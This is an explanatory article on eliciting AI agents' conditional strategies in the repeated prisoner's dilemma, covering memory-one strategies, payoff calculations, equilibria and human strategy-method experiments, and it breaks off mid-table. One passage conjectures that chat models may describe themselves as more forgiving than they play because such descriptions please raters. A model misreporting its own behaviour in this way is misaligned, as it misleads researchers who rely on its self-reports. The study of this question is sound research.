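# Eliciting conditional strategies from AI agents in repeated games

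## Repeated games, histories and strategies

In game theory, a strategy is a complete rule that gives a move for every situation in which a player might have to choose. When the same two players meet repeatedly, those situations include everything that may already have happened between them, so the rule has to cover how a player treats someone who has always cooperated, someone who has cheated once, and someone who cheated and then made amends. Any single game passes through only a few of these situations, so a researcher who watches an artificial agent play one game learns only a small part of its rule. Eliciting a conditional strategy means obtaining the rest. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) points out that the whole rule can be used to calculate how the agent would fare against opponents it has not yet been seen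 to play.

### The game

Most of this work uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each earns 3 points. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in his computer tournaments of the early 1980s, and Pal and colleagues use them for language models.

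In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players reason this way, each gets 1 point, though each could have had 3 if both had cooperated. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than mutual cooperation, since alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5 points a round.

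Repetition can make cooperation the better choice, because a player who defects now may earn fewer points later. Suppose the game ends after each round with a stopping probability *w* of 0.1, so that it lasts ten rounds on average, and the other player cooperates until the first defection and defects forever after. Steady cooperation then earns an expected 3 × 10 = 30 points. Defection from the start earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of an expected nine further rounds, for a total of 14. If *w* is 0.8 instead, the expected length drops to 1.25 rounds, cooperation earns 3.75 points and defection earns 5.25, so the threat of punishment no longer deters defection. Game theorists call the influence of later rounds on present choices the shadow of the future.

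It matters that the players do not know which round is the last. If they know there will be exactly ten rounds, a self-interested player defects in round ten because no later round can be affected. Both players can foresee this, so cooperating in round nine gains them nothing either, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* adds that people behave much the same in long games of fixed length and in games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds, which casts some doubt on the argument's assumptions about rationality.

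### Moves, histories and courses of play

A *move* is a choice of C (cooperate) or D (defect). A *history* is the record of both players' moves up to the present round. In the notation for a single round, the agent's own move comes first, so CD means that the agent cooperated and the other player defected. The other player would write the same round as DC. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) defines a *strategy* as a rule that determines from the history so far whether the player cooperates next. The rule may give a probability of cooperating instead of a fixed move.

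A *course of play* is the sequence of moves that two strategies produce when played against each other. For example, suppose a tit-for-tat player, who cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, plays ten rounds against a player who always defects. With tit-for-tat's move written first, the course is CD in round one and DD in the next nine. The tit-for-tat player scores 9 points and the defector scores 14. Two deterministic strategies always produce the same course. If either player randomises, the pair of strategies gives each possible course a probability.

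Different strategies can produce the same course of play, and most of the difficulty of elicitation comes from this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with a permanent defector as the opponent. One player always defects too. Another defects unless the opponent cooperated at, say, the fifteenth opportunity. These two players play identically against the permanent defector, because it never cooperates. Histories that occur when two given players meet are *on-path* for that pair, and all others are *off-path*. The record of play doesn't show how a strategy would respond to off-path histories, but those responses can explain the record. For example, two players may cooperate for a hundred rounds because each would punish the other for defecting.

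### Strategies with a short memory

Researchers make the problem manageable by limiting how much of the history a strategy may use. A *memory-one* strategy depends only on the last round. It consists of five probabilities of cooperating, written (p0; pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD). The first, p0, applies to the first round, and each of the others applies after the outcome in its subscript, which lists the agent's own move first. For example, pCD is the probability that the agent cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and the other player defected.

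Schmid and colleagues show that simpler families of strategies are special cases of this one. An unconditional strategy has the same number in all four places after the semicolon. A reactive strategy depends only on the other player's last move, so pCC = pDC and pCD = pDD. The strategies below recur throughout the literature.

| Strategy | (p0; pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD) | Rule in words |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | (1; 1,1,1,1) | Cooperate whatever happens |
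| Always defect | (0; 0,0,0,0) | Defect whatever happens |
| Tit-for-tat | (1; 1,0,1,0) | Cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat | (1; 1,q,1,q) | As tit-for-tat, but cooperate with probability q after the other player's defection |
| Grim trigger | (1; 1,0,0,0) | Cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for ever |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | (1; 1,0,0,1) | Repeat the last move after earning 3 or 5, change it after earning 0 or 1 |
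| Forgiver | (1; 1,0,1,1) | Defect only after having cooperated while the other player defected |

The generosity q has no single agreed value. Pal and colleagues require only that it be small and above zero. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) sets it at 1 − c/b for a version of the game in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. For general payoffs the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a formula that takes the smaller of two fractions, and with the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 these come to 1/3 and 1/2. So q is one third. (The entry itself gives 25%, which does not follow from its own formula.)

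The five-number notation in the table doesn't fully capture grim trigger. The rule in words depends on whether anyone has ever defected, while the five-number version depends only on the previous round. The two versions behave the same as long as the player follows its rule without mistakes, because after the first defection it always defects and so never sees CC again. But if it accidentally cooperates in a round in which the other player also cooperates, the five-number version goes back to cooperating, while the original keeps defecting.

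All of these strategies except "always defect" open with cooperation and continue it after CC, so any two of the others will cooperate with each other in every round. Even a thousand such rounds would not distinguish a player who never punishes from one who never forgives. If the other player defects only in round three, the tit-for-tat player and the Forgiver both defect in round four and then return to cooperation. The grim-trigger player and the win-stay, lose-shift player both defect from round four onwards, the latter because defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points and so counts as a win. Separating the members of each pair takes a round of mutual defection, after which the Forgiver and the win-stay, lose-shift player cooperate while the other two defect. An observer therefore needs to see the agent's move after CD, after DC and after DD, none of which occurs in an ordinary game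 between cooperative players.

### How large a full strategy is

Each round has four possible outcomes, so the number of histories grows fourfold with every round. Before round one there is a single, empty history. Before round two there are 4, before round three 16, and before round ten 262,144. Over a game of ten rounds this makes

1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁹ = (4¹⁰ − 1)/3 = 349,525

points at which a full strategy must give a move.

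A shorter list is enough for a deterministic plan. Because the plan fixes the agent's moves, the other player's moves determine the whole history, and the agent has to answer only for each possible sequence of the other player's moves, which gives 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹ = 1,023 cases. The short list leaves out what the agent would do after departing from its own plan. It also does not work for an agent that randomises, because the same moves by the other player can then occur with different moves by the agent. Even the short list allows 2¹⁰²³ possible plans, a number with 308 digits.

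Limiting a strategy's memory reduces the number of answers needed to specify it. A memory-one strategy requires 5 answers, one for the first round and four for the possible outcomes of the previous round. A *memory-two* strategy requires 21, with one for the first round, four for the second, and sixteen for all later rounds, one for each possible outcome of the previous two rounds. Memory-three requires 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85. The number of possible strategies grows much faster than the number of answers. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) leaves the opening rounds aside, which gives 2⁴ = 16 deterministic memory-one strategies and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 deterministic memory-two strategies, many of which are hard to interpret.

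Whether five answers are enough depends on the agent. Schmid and colleagues regard memory-one strategies as good approximations to human and animal behaviour. Glynatsi and colleagues are more reserved. They write that one round of memory explains some of the regularities, but that people often take more than the last round into account, and that longer memory seems to matter most in noisy games, where players sometimes defect by mistake. Five answers cannot describe a player of tit-for-two-tats, for example, who defects only after the other player has defected twice in a row. What this player does after CD depends on the round before, so a question that leaves out that round has no correct answer. The player will still give an answer if pressed, and the researcher will record it as a number.

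### Language models as players

Most of the artificial agents in these experiments are large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Given a *prompt*, the text that a user or experimenter supplies, a model uses these predictions to produce its answer piece by piece. For each piece, it computes a probability for every candidate, and a setting called *temperature* controls how the program chooses among them. At temperature zero it takes the most probable candidate, and higher temperatures give less probable ones a better chance.

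An *independent call* is a separate request to the model that carries nothing over from earlier requests. The model's only record of the game is the prompt, so the experimenter decides how long its memory is. To find a memory-one strategy, Pal and colleagues describe the rules and payoffs in the prompt, state what each side did in the previous round, and ask for a single letter. To let models play actual games, they list every round so far. A model's moves may differ between the two prompts.

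Researchers need to repeat each call because a model can answer identical prompts differently, even at settings meant to prevent this. With the temperature at zero, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in the opening round in 41 of 50 calls. Researchers use such frequencies to estimate the probabilities in the strategy. At fifty calls for each history, a memory-one strategy takes 250 calls per model and a memory-two strategy takes 1,050. The full tree of a ten-round game would take about 17.5 million calls, whereas Pal and colleagues used about 40,000 for their entire study of five models.

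### Obtaining the strategy

A researcher can learn an agent's strategy in several ways. One is to present each possible history to the agent and record its move. Pal and colleagues do this, adapting the *strategy method* from experiments with people, in which a player states a move for every situation before knowing which will arise. Another is to have the agent write its strategy down, as a rule in ordinary language or as a computer program that anyone can run against any opponent. A third is to infer from recorded games the strategy that best accounts for the moves. Finally, some agents have learned the game by trial and error, and training gives them a *policy*, a function from situations to moves or probabilities of moves, which a researcher can inspect directly or test on histories they choose.

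However a researcher obtains a strategy from an agent, the agent may not play it. This problem hardly arose in Axelrod's tournaments, because game theorists submitted programs and those programs made the moves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Danielson treats a conditional strategy as an algorithm that defines a kind of player, not as an intention that a player forms. If it were an intention, one could ask why the player should carry it out when the time comes.

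A language model's answers about hypothetical histories, or its written description of how it would play, do not bind its later moves. Each move comes from a new call, usually with a longer prompt, and the model may not do what it said. If it said that it would forgive a defection after one round of punishment, a game in which nobody defects cannot show whether it would.

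## What theory says an elicited strategy can show

### What a record of play leaves open

Even a complete record of an agent's games may not determine its memory-one strategy. The probability that a candidate strategy would produce the record is a product with one factor for each of the agent's moves. Cooperation after CD contributes a factor of pCD, defection after CD contributes 1 − pCD, and the other histories work the same way. If CD never came up, pCD does not appear in the product, so every value from 0 to 1 fits the record equally well. More rounds of mutual cooperation improve only the estimate of pCC.

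Two strategies are *observationally equivalent* against an opponent when they give every possible course of play the same probability. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift and Forgiver are all equivalent against an opponent who always cooperates. Against one who always defects, tit-for-tat and grim trigger cooperate once and then defect in every round, while the other two cooperate only in odd-numbered rounds. Against an opponent who defects exactly once, tit-for-tat plays the same way as Forgiver, and grim trigger the same way as win-stay-lose-shift. So a researcher who can choose the opponents needs only two games to tell these four strategies apart.

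### One accidental defection

A mistaken defection can reveal parts of a strategy that play against a cooperative opponent does not. Suppose two copies of the same strategy have been cooperating, one defects by mistake, and neither makes another mistake.

If one of two grim trigger players defects by mistake, both defect from the next round onwards and earn 1 point a round. With tit-for-tat, each player copies the other's last move, so the player who slipped goes back to cooperating while the other defects. They swap roles every round after that, each alternating between 5 points and 0, for an average of 2.5. Two Forgivers do the same, because their rule still requires a player to retaliate after cooperating with a defector. With win-stay, lose-shift, the player who slipped has just earned 5 and defects again, while the other has earned 0 and switches to defection. After that single round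 of mutual defection, in which both earn 1, both switch back to cooperating.

| Two copies of | Player who slips, from the slip onwards | Other player | Points per round after one slip | Points per round with rare slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | D D D D … | C D D D … | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | D C D C … | C D C D … | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Forgiver | D C D C … | C D C D … | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D D C C … | C D C C … | 3 | 3 |

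The last column gives the long-run average if slips keep happening, but very rarely, and either player is equally likely to make them. Tit-for-tat and Forgiver differ in this column. For both, a slip during mutual cooperation starts the alternation, and another slip ends it. If the player due to retaliate cooperates instead, cooperation returns. If the player due to cooperate defects instead, both have defected. Two tit-for-tat players then keep defecting until the next slip, whereas two Forgivers go straight back to cooperating. The tit-for-tat pair therefore spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half alternating, while the Forgiver pair spends half its time cooperating and half alternating.

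Mixed pairs can do much worse. Suppose a Forgiver and a grim-trigger player have identical records of cooperation until one of them defects by mistake. Whichever one slips, the grim-trigger player then defects forever. The Forgiver alternates between cooperating, which earns 0, and retaliating, which earns 1, because it cooperates again after both defect. It averages 0.5, while the grim-trigger player alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3, as it did before the slip.

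### Computing payoffs from the five numbers

With the whole strategy in hand, a researcher can work out such cases without waiting for accidents. Two memory-one strategies turn the repeated game into a *Markov chain*, a process that moves between a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on the present state. The states here are CC, CD, DC and DD. Write p for the agent's probabilities and r for the opponent's. After CD the agent cooperates with probability pCD. The opponent, for whom the same round was DC, cooperates with probability rDC. The next round is therefore

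- CC with probability pCD × rDC,
- CD with probability pCD × (1 − rDC),
- DC with probability (1 − pCD) × rDC,
- DD with probability (1 − pCD) × (1 − rDC).

The other three states each give a row of four numbers in the same way, and the four rows form a matrix M. The opening probabilities p0 and r0 give the chances of the four outcomes in round one, which form a row v.

The game reaches round *t* with probability (1 − w)^(t−1). Pal and colleagues weight each round's expected payoff by that probability, add up all the rounds and multiply by w, which turns the total into an average per round. The sum is a geometric series, so it has a short form:

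π = w · v · [I − (1 − w)M]⁻¹ · g

Here I is the identity matrix and g = (3, 0, 5, 1) lists the agent's payoff in each state. For example, a generous tit-for-tat player that forgives a third of the time earns 0 in round one against a permanent defector and an average of 2/3 in every later round. The defector earns 5 in round one and an average of 7/3 in every later round. At w = 0.1, the generous player earns 0.6 a round overall and the defector earns 2.6.

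For an endless game, with w = 0, the formula cannot be used because the matrix in brackets has no inverse. Pal and colleagues instead find the cycles in which play can end up, average the payoff over each cycle, and weight each average by the probability that play reaches that cycle. Suppose two tit-for-tat players open with cooperation with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. They cooperate forever with probability 0.24, defect forever with probability 0.24, and otherwise take turns defecting, so each expects 2.26 points a round. Many earlier papers instead assume that players occasionally slip, which makes the opening move irrelevant and gives the same pair 2.25. The two conventions nearly agree here, but for two grim-trigger players who open with cooperation, the cycle method gives 3 points a round and the assumption of slips gives 1.

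All of this treats the elicited numbers as exact, but some results are very sensitive to small errors. Suppose an agent plays grim trigger, except that it cooperates with probability 0.97 after mutual cooperation. If a researcher tests that case with fifty independent calls, there is a 22% chance that the agent cooperates in all of them. The researcher would then record pCC = 1 and calculate that the agent earns 3 points a round against its own copy. In games that last a hundred rounds on average, the true figure is about 1.3, because one copy usually defects fairly early and neither ever cooperates again.

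### Equilibrium, partners and rivals

A strategy is a Nash equilibrium, in the sense that Pal and colleagues test, if no opponent earns more against it than it earns against a copy of itself. There are infinitely many possible opponents, but a memory-one player's next move depends only on the last round, so an opponent gains nothing by remembering more or by randomising. Pal and colleagues rely on a theorem by Levínský, Neyman and Zelený, which reduces the test to the 2⁵ = 32 deterministic memory-one opponents. For a memory-two strategy, the number of comparisons rises to 2²¹, or about 2.1 million.

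A *partner* strategy passes this test and also earns the full 3 points a round against its own copy. A *rival* strategy earns at least as much as any opponent it plays. Always defecting is a rival strategy and an equilibrium, but not a partner. In an endless game, grim trigger is all three, because an opponent can exploit it only once and one round doesn't affect an average over infinitely many rounds. If w is above zero, no strategy that opens with cooperation can be a rival, because a permanent defector earns 5 points to its 0 in the first round and never loses that lead.

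A strategy can pass the partner test and still do poorly after the agent slips. The test covers everything an opponent might do but not the agent's own slips. All four strategies in the table above are partners at w = 0, but their earnings after one slip range from 1 to 3 points a round.

### Why Forgiver is an equilibrium only in endless games

Suppose an opponent always defects against a Forgiver. In round one the Forgiver cooperates and the opponent earns 5. The Forgiver retaliates in round two, and the opponent earns 1. Both have now defected, so the Forgiver cooperates in round three and the opponent earns 5 again. The opponent's payoffs are therefore 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. If d = 1 − w is the chance that the game continues after each round, the average per round is

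(1 − d)(5 + d + 5d² + d³ + …) = (1 − d)(5 + d)/(1 − d²) = (5 + d)/(1 + d).

Forgiver earns 3 per round against a copy of itself. Always defecting against Forgiver earns more when 5 + d > 3 + 3d, which is true whenever d is less than 1. So Forgiver is not an equilibrium for any stopping probability above zero.

At w = 0 the defector earns exactly 3 per round, the same as from mutual cooperation. No other opponent can earn more, so Forgiver is an equilibrium there. After defecting, Forgiver cooperates in the next round whatever the opponent did. Any opponent's game therefore consists of single rounds of mutual cooperation, worth 3, and two-round spells in which the opponent defects for 5 and then gets 1 or 0 while Forgiver retaliates. Neither averages more than 3 per round.

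How much this failure matters depends on w. At w = 0.01, when a game lasts a hundred rounds on average, an opponent can gain at most 0.01 points a round by exploiting a Forgiver, which hardly anyone would notice. The maximum gain rises to 0.11 points at w = 0.1 and 0.67 at w = 0.5. Pal and colleagues instead measure the share of a million randomly chosen memory-one opponents that earn more against a strategy than the strategy earns against itself. For Forgiver, this share is about 2% at w = 0.01, 22% at w = 0.1, 50% at w = 0.2 and 100% at w = 0.5. Above w = 1/3, an opponent gains from a defection even if it cooperates during the retaliation.

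The result also depends on the payoffs, because with Axelrod's numbers 5 + 1 happens to equal 3 + 3. Pal and colleagues also use a version that pays 10 for mutual cooperation, 0 to a lone cooperator, 10 + x to a lone defector and x for mutual defection. By the same algebra, Forgiver is an equilibrium in this version whenever x ≤ 10d/(1 + d). That limit is 5 in an endless game and just under 5 at w = 0.01. Their 32-way test gives matching results for whole-number values of x from 1 to 9, with Forgiver passing up to x = 5 in the endless game and up to x = 4 at w = 0.01.

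With Axelrod's payoffs, grim trigger is an equilibrium as long as w is at most 1/2, since a defector earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. Tit-for-tat is an equilibrium only if w is at most 1/3, because an opponent can alternate between defecting and cooperating and earn 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. The result for Forgiver also applies to win-stay, lose-shift, since a permanent defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on against both.

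For generous tit-for-tat, the limit is on the generosity q. An opponent who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points immediately and loses 3(1 − q) in the next round, if there is one. Generosity is therefore safe only up to 1 − 2/(3d), which is 0.33 in an endless game and 0.26 at w = 0.1. Fifty calls are too few to measure q precisely enough to check this. One model that Pal and colleagues studied cooperated in 13 of 50 calls after CD, which gives an estimate of 0.26 with an interval from 0.16 to 0.40 that contains both limits.

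### Choosing a plan once and tossing a coin every round

A probability such as pCD = 0.5 suggests that an agent randomises afresh each time that history comes up, which game theorists call a *behaviour strategy*. An agent can also use a *mixed strategy*, choosing a complete plan at random before the game and following it without further randomness.

Two agents can have the same elicited strategy and still score very differently. Suppose Anna tosses a coin before the game and then either always cooperates or always defects, while Bert tosses a coin in every round. If a researcher asks about one history at a time and restarts the agent for each question, both cooperate half the time after every history, so both are recorded as (0.5; 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). But in a ten-round game against grim trigger, Anna averages 22 points, earning 30 in half her games and 14 in the other half. Bert averages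 12 because he nearly always sets off the punishment early.

Harold Kuhn's theorem, published in 1953, seems at first to rule this out. If a player remembers everything they have seen and done, every mixed strategy has a matching behaviour strategy that produces each course of play with the same probability as the mixed strategy does, whoever the opponent is. The reverse also holds. Anna's equivalent behaviour strategy is (0.5; 1, 1, 0, 0), which means tossing a coin in round one and repeating her own last move from then on.

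The separate questions don't capture this because the researcher imposes the history instead of letting Anna's plan produce it. The theorem requires the chance of cooperating after a history to be calculated only over the plans that could have led to that history. If Anna has cooperated so far, her plan must be to always cooperate, so her next move is certain. But when the researcher starts her afresh and tells her that she cooperated last round, she draws a new plan, and half the time it is one under which she would never have cooperated. Her answers correctly show what she does in each separate question, but they don't show how her moves in different rounds are linked, so a researcher can use them to reconstruct only an agent like Bert.

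The condition about memory matters too. Suppose an agent tosses a coin before the game to choose between grim trigger and always cooperating. After the opponent's first defection, it cooperates with probability one half. If it does cooperate, and the opponent defects again twenty rounds later, it is certain to cooperate again. The last round was CD both times, but the probabilities differ, so no memory-one behaviour strategy can reproduce this agent.

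The problem is smaller for a language model than for a person. An independent call carries nothing over from earlier ones, so the model cannot keep a private plan between calls. In actual play, too, it randomises afresh each time, given what it can read. This changes if the agent keeps notes or carries its earlier reasoning forward, or if the researcher pools answers from several models or several prompt wordings. A pooled average of 0.5 may describe a group in which half always forgive and half never do.

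### When stating a strategy differs from playing it

An agent that knows its own strategy perfectly may still have reason to state one thing and play another. Chen and Schonger, in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method I*, set out when this happens, by comparing the strategy method with direct response. The researcher chooses the money payoffs but does not observe what the players care about. Any combination of stated strategies leads to some end point of the original game. Chen and Schonger call the two procedures strategically equivalent if, for each player, there are constants α and β > 0 such that

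utility of the stated strategies = α + β × utility of reaching the same end point in play

for every combination the players could state. Changing the scale of utility in this way makes no difference to anyone's choices, so the condition amounts to saying that the parts of a strategy that never come into play must not affect how a player feels about the result.

Players who care only about their own money meet this condition. So do players who also care about the other side's money, for instance because they dislike inequality, since their preferences still depend only on the payoffs at the end point. Players with some other motives do not meet it.

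The paper illustrates this with a small ultimatum game. A proposer divides $4 either fairly, with $2 each, or unfairly, with $3 for herself and $1 for the responder. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts either offer, so the proposer makes the unfair one. If the responder also feels a loss of honour worth α, between 0 and 1, whenever she accepts an unfair offer, she still accepts because 1 − α is more than nothing, and the two procedures still agree. They can differ if she feels the same loss merely from committing to accept an unfair offer, even if none arrives. In direct play she never makes such a commitment, so nothing changes. Under the strategy method, if the proposer makes the fair offer, a responder who committed to accept any offer gets 2 − α, and one who committed to reject unfair offers gets 2. This creates a second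 equilibrium, in which the responder commits to reject unfair offers and the proposer makes a fair one.

In another of their examples, a player is more willing to state a principle when she doesn't expect to have to act on it. A responder may be offered 10 or 25 out of 50, and gets a private satisfaction b, less than 10, from not accepting the low offer. If she is actually offered 10, she takes it, since 10 is more than b. If she is asked in advance, she compares b with the expected cost of keeping her word, which is 10p if she thinks the low offer has probability p. So whenever p is below b/10, she states that she will refuse the low offer. With b = 5, she does this whenever she thinks the low offer is less likely than not.

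Some motives beyond money don't have this effect. In an example from Chen and Schonger, the responder wants to be kind to a proposer who sends one message and unkind to a proposer who sends another. Her feelings depend on more than payoffs, but only on what actually happens in the game, so the two procedures lead to the same result.

Chen and Schonger's games have only two moves, and part of their formal argument uses a theorem about games in which players move one at a time, unlike the prisoner's dilemma. Their point about motives still applies. Two cooperative players never reach CD, so a player who likes to think of itself as forgiving can state a high pCD without losing points. In an actual game, it can show forgiveness only after the other player has exploited it, when another cooperative move may lose it more points. A player who likes to think of itself as hard to exploit has the same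 reason to state a low pCD. Threats also become easier to make if statements are binding. Chen and Schonger quote the economist Alvin Roth's remark that a game in which players state their strategies simultaneously has no subgames, which means that a player never has to decide again whether the punishment is worth carrying out.

### The number of options on offer

In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) consider a cause unrelated to motives. In the centipede game, two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger of two payoffs, which ends the game, or passes, which makes the larger payoff grow. In the six-stage version, each player has up to three turns. A researcher can let them play, ask each for a *full strategy*, or ask each for a *reduced strategy*. A full strategy is a choice of take or pass for every turn, including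 turns that the player's own earlier choice rules out, so there are eight. A reduced strategy is only the turn at which the player will take, if any, so there are four.

A player who chooses at random in direct play takes at the first turn with probability 1/2, at the second with 1/4, at the third with 1/8, and never with 1/8. Choosing at random among the eight full strategies gives the same probabilities, as an instance of Kuhn's theorem, because four of the eight begin with taking. Choosing at random among the four reduced strategies gives 1/4 to each, so the player tends to take later. In the dynamic cognitive hierarchy, the theory that Hu and colleagues use, every thinking player allows for the possibility that the other is choosing at random. Since payoffs grow as the game goes on, thinking players also take later when choosing among reduced strategies.

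The theory thus predicts a gap between play and reduced strategies but none between play and full strategies. Hu and colleagues take the first prediction from a theorem of Lin and Palfrey (2024), which covers centipede games whose payoffs satisfy a mild condition, and the second from a result of Battigalli (2023). They add an experiment with people, and its results mostly match the predictions. Standard equilibrium theory cannot explain such a gap, because it predicts that the first player will take immediately under all three procedures.

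The size and direction of this effect may not carry over to the prisoner's dilemma, but the warning about menus does apply. History-by-history elicitation offers the same two options as a real round, C and D, but a list of famous strategies does not. Six of the seven strategies in the opening table of this subject begin with cooperation, so an agent that picked one at random would look cooperative in round one 86% of the time, compared with 50% if it chose at random between C and D.

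### Which reasons could apply to an AI agent

Chen and Schonger's argument applies least to history-by-history elicitation. The prompts that Pal and colleagues use present the previous round as something that has already happened, give the points both sides received, and mention no other histories. Going by the text, the model is being asked to make a move in a game, not to state a policy or commit to anything. The argument applies much more to requests for a written rule or a program, where the model sets out its retaliation and forgiveness together for someone to read.

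It is unclear whether a language model cares about anything in the way a responder cares about her honour, but the argument doesn't depend on feelings. Equivalence can fail whenever something other than the game's outcome influences the answer. Developers train chat models partly on people's judgements of their replies, so a model might describe itself as more forgiving than it is in play because such descriptions tend to please. This is a conjecture, but there is evidence that payoffs are not the only influence. Pal and colleagues shifted the strategies of all five models by adding the sentence "Be a saint" to the prompt without changing the payoffs.

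An agent that learned the game by trial and error, with its own points as the only reward, is closer to the player for whom the two procedures are equivalent, because it was never rewarded for how a strategy looked. But the equivalence applies to players who choose well, and such an agent has had little chance to learn good responses to histories it rarely encountered.

Psychologists and economists have also explained differences between the two procedures by emotion, which runs higher when a player faces a real betrayal, and by the tedium of answering many hypothetical questions. Tedium cannot build up over independent calls to a model. Whether anything in a model resembles the effect of a real betrayal is an open question, but the procedures also differ in how much the model has to read. In the dynamic cognitive hierarchy, players revise their opinion of the opponent as the game unfolds.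 Nine rounds of mutual cooperation followed by one defection give good reason to suspect a mistake, while a prompt that describes only the defection gives none. A model following a single strategy could therefore sensibly forgive in the longer prompt and retaliate in the shorter one.

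## Experiments with people: stated strategies and actual play

### Selten's method and Axelrod's tournaments

The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the strategy method in 1967, using a repeated game about investment in a market with a few competing firms. His participants played the game several times before he asked them for complete strategies. Because the game was complicated, he also let them discuss it in groups and gave them individual advice. Most later experimenters dropped the practice games and the advice and used simpler games, usually with two players who each move once.

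Axelrod asked experts to write programs for the two tournaments he reported in 1980, and tit-for-tat won both. In 1997 Selten and colleagues asked experienced laboratory participants to program a strategy in Pascal for a 20-round game between two unequal firms.

A program doesn't show whether its author would have made the same moves against a real opponent, one round at a time. Economists have mostly studied this by having some participants specify their choices for every situation in advance (the strategy method) and others choose as the game unfolds (direct response).

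### Games in which each player moves once

Brandts and Charness (2011) surveyed 29 comparisons of the two methods in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference, and nine gave mixed results. This tally can overstate the agreement, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

Participants punished substantially less under the strategy method than in actual play. This matters for repeated games, where the prospect of retaliation often keeps players cooperating. If the same gap exists there, someone who says she would retaliate half the time after CD will retaliate more often in play, so her stated strategy will make her look more forgiving than she is.

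Comparisons between conditions seem safer. Brandts and Charness found no treatment effect that appeared under the strategy method but not under direct response. So if people state harsher strategies when the temptation to defect is larger, they probably also play more harshly then. The strategy method could still miss effects that appear under direct response. The finding is also little evidence of whether people who state a 50% retaliation rate would retaliate half the time in a game.

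The survey also suggests that the methods differ more often when participants make fewer conditional choices, so a long questionnaire need not be worse than a short one. Results can vary even within one type of game. García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík (2020) ran four centipede games. People tended to stop later under the strategy method in the two games with symmetric incentives, but the methods gave similar results in the two with asymmetric incentives.

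*Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) describes a much larger test, with over 8,000 participants on Amazon's online labour market, Mechanical Turk. They played a small ultimatum game and a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player responds to the first player's move. Some second players responded after seeing that move, while others stated in advance how they would respond to each possible move. The researchers also varied what participants learned about how first players tend to choose. Each participant was in only one of the four resulting conditions.

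Second players were about as willing to reward cooperation and to reject unfair offers under either method. Under the strategy method, they less often rejected a fair offer or cooperated with a first player who had defected. The researchers interpret this as a reduction in mistakes, which is sensible for a game that ends after the second move, where cooperating with a defector costs money and can't lead to anything better.

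In a repeated game, the same response might be deliberate forgiveness. If the strategy method lowers pCD there, the researcher can't tell from pCD alone whether the method has removed mistakes or suppressed generosity. The result also fits poorly with the survey's finding on punishment, because people in this experiment punished unfair offers by rejecting them equally often under both methods. The direction of any bias in stated retaliation is therefore uncertain even for people.

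### Letting people build a strategy for a repeated game

To elicit strategies for a repeated game, an experiment must let participants enter a rule that covers many histories. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) asked people to design memory-one strategies and, in a further treatment, let them choose more complex ones from a list. The stopping probability ranged from 0.05 to 0.5. Participants first played directly, then wrote strategies they could still override, and finally had to let their strategies play for them. They received cash vouchers. According to the instructions, their earnings depended partly on their own decisions, partly on other people's and partly on chance.

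Most of the strategies people chose were always defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger, and the proportions varied systematically with the parameters of the game. Eliciting strategies had no detectable effect on how much people cooperated. Dal Bó and Fréchette also used the stated strategies to check statistical methods that infer strategies from moves, and found those methods do fairly well.

A memory-one form can only return memory-one strategies, however. Romero and Rosokha (2017), in *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, a working paper that preceded the journal version of 2018, removed most of that restriction. Their participants built strategies from if-then rules. Each rule names a sequence of recent rounds and the move to make after it, and the sequence can be as long as the participant likes. If several rules fit the history, the longest one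 decides. Everyone also needs a rule for the first round and a default rule for histories that no other rule covers. Tit-for-tat takes four rules:

- cooperate in the first round;
- cooperate by default;
- defect after CD;
- defect after DD.

The researchers recruited 116 students at Purdue University and analysed the 82 who answered at least 18 of 20 quiz questions about the interface correctly. Each game had a 0.05 probability of ending after each round, so games lasted 20 rounds on average. Each player received 32 points for mutual cooperation and 25 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector received 50 points and the cooperator received 12. Participants saw the moves labelled W and Y.

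All participants began by playing ten games directly. One group then spent ten games building rules, while the other played directly for ten more games before spending ten building rules. During the rule-building games, participants could edit their rules at any time and override the moves the rules prescribed. The rules were then locked and played 30 games, which accounted for half of the money participants could earn from play.

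### What people chose

About 60% of the rule sets did not exactly match any of 20 strategies common in the literature, though many came close. Romero and Rosokha had the rule sets play against random sequences of moves, grouped those that behaved alike, and named each group after the standard strategy closest to its most representative member. The table compares the groups' shares with those that Dal Bó and Fréchette had reported for the same payoffs and stopping probability.

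| Strategy | Dal Bó and Fréchette | Romero and Rosokha |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 25% | 30% |
| Grim trigger | 6% | 21% |
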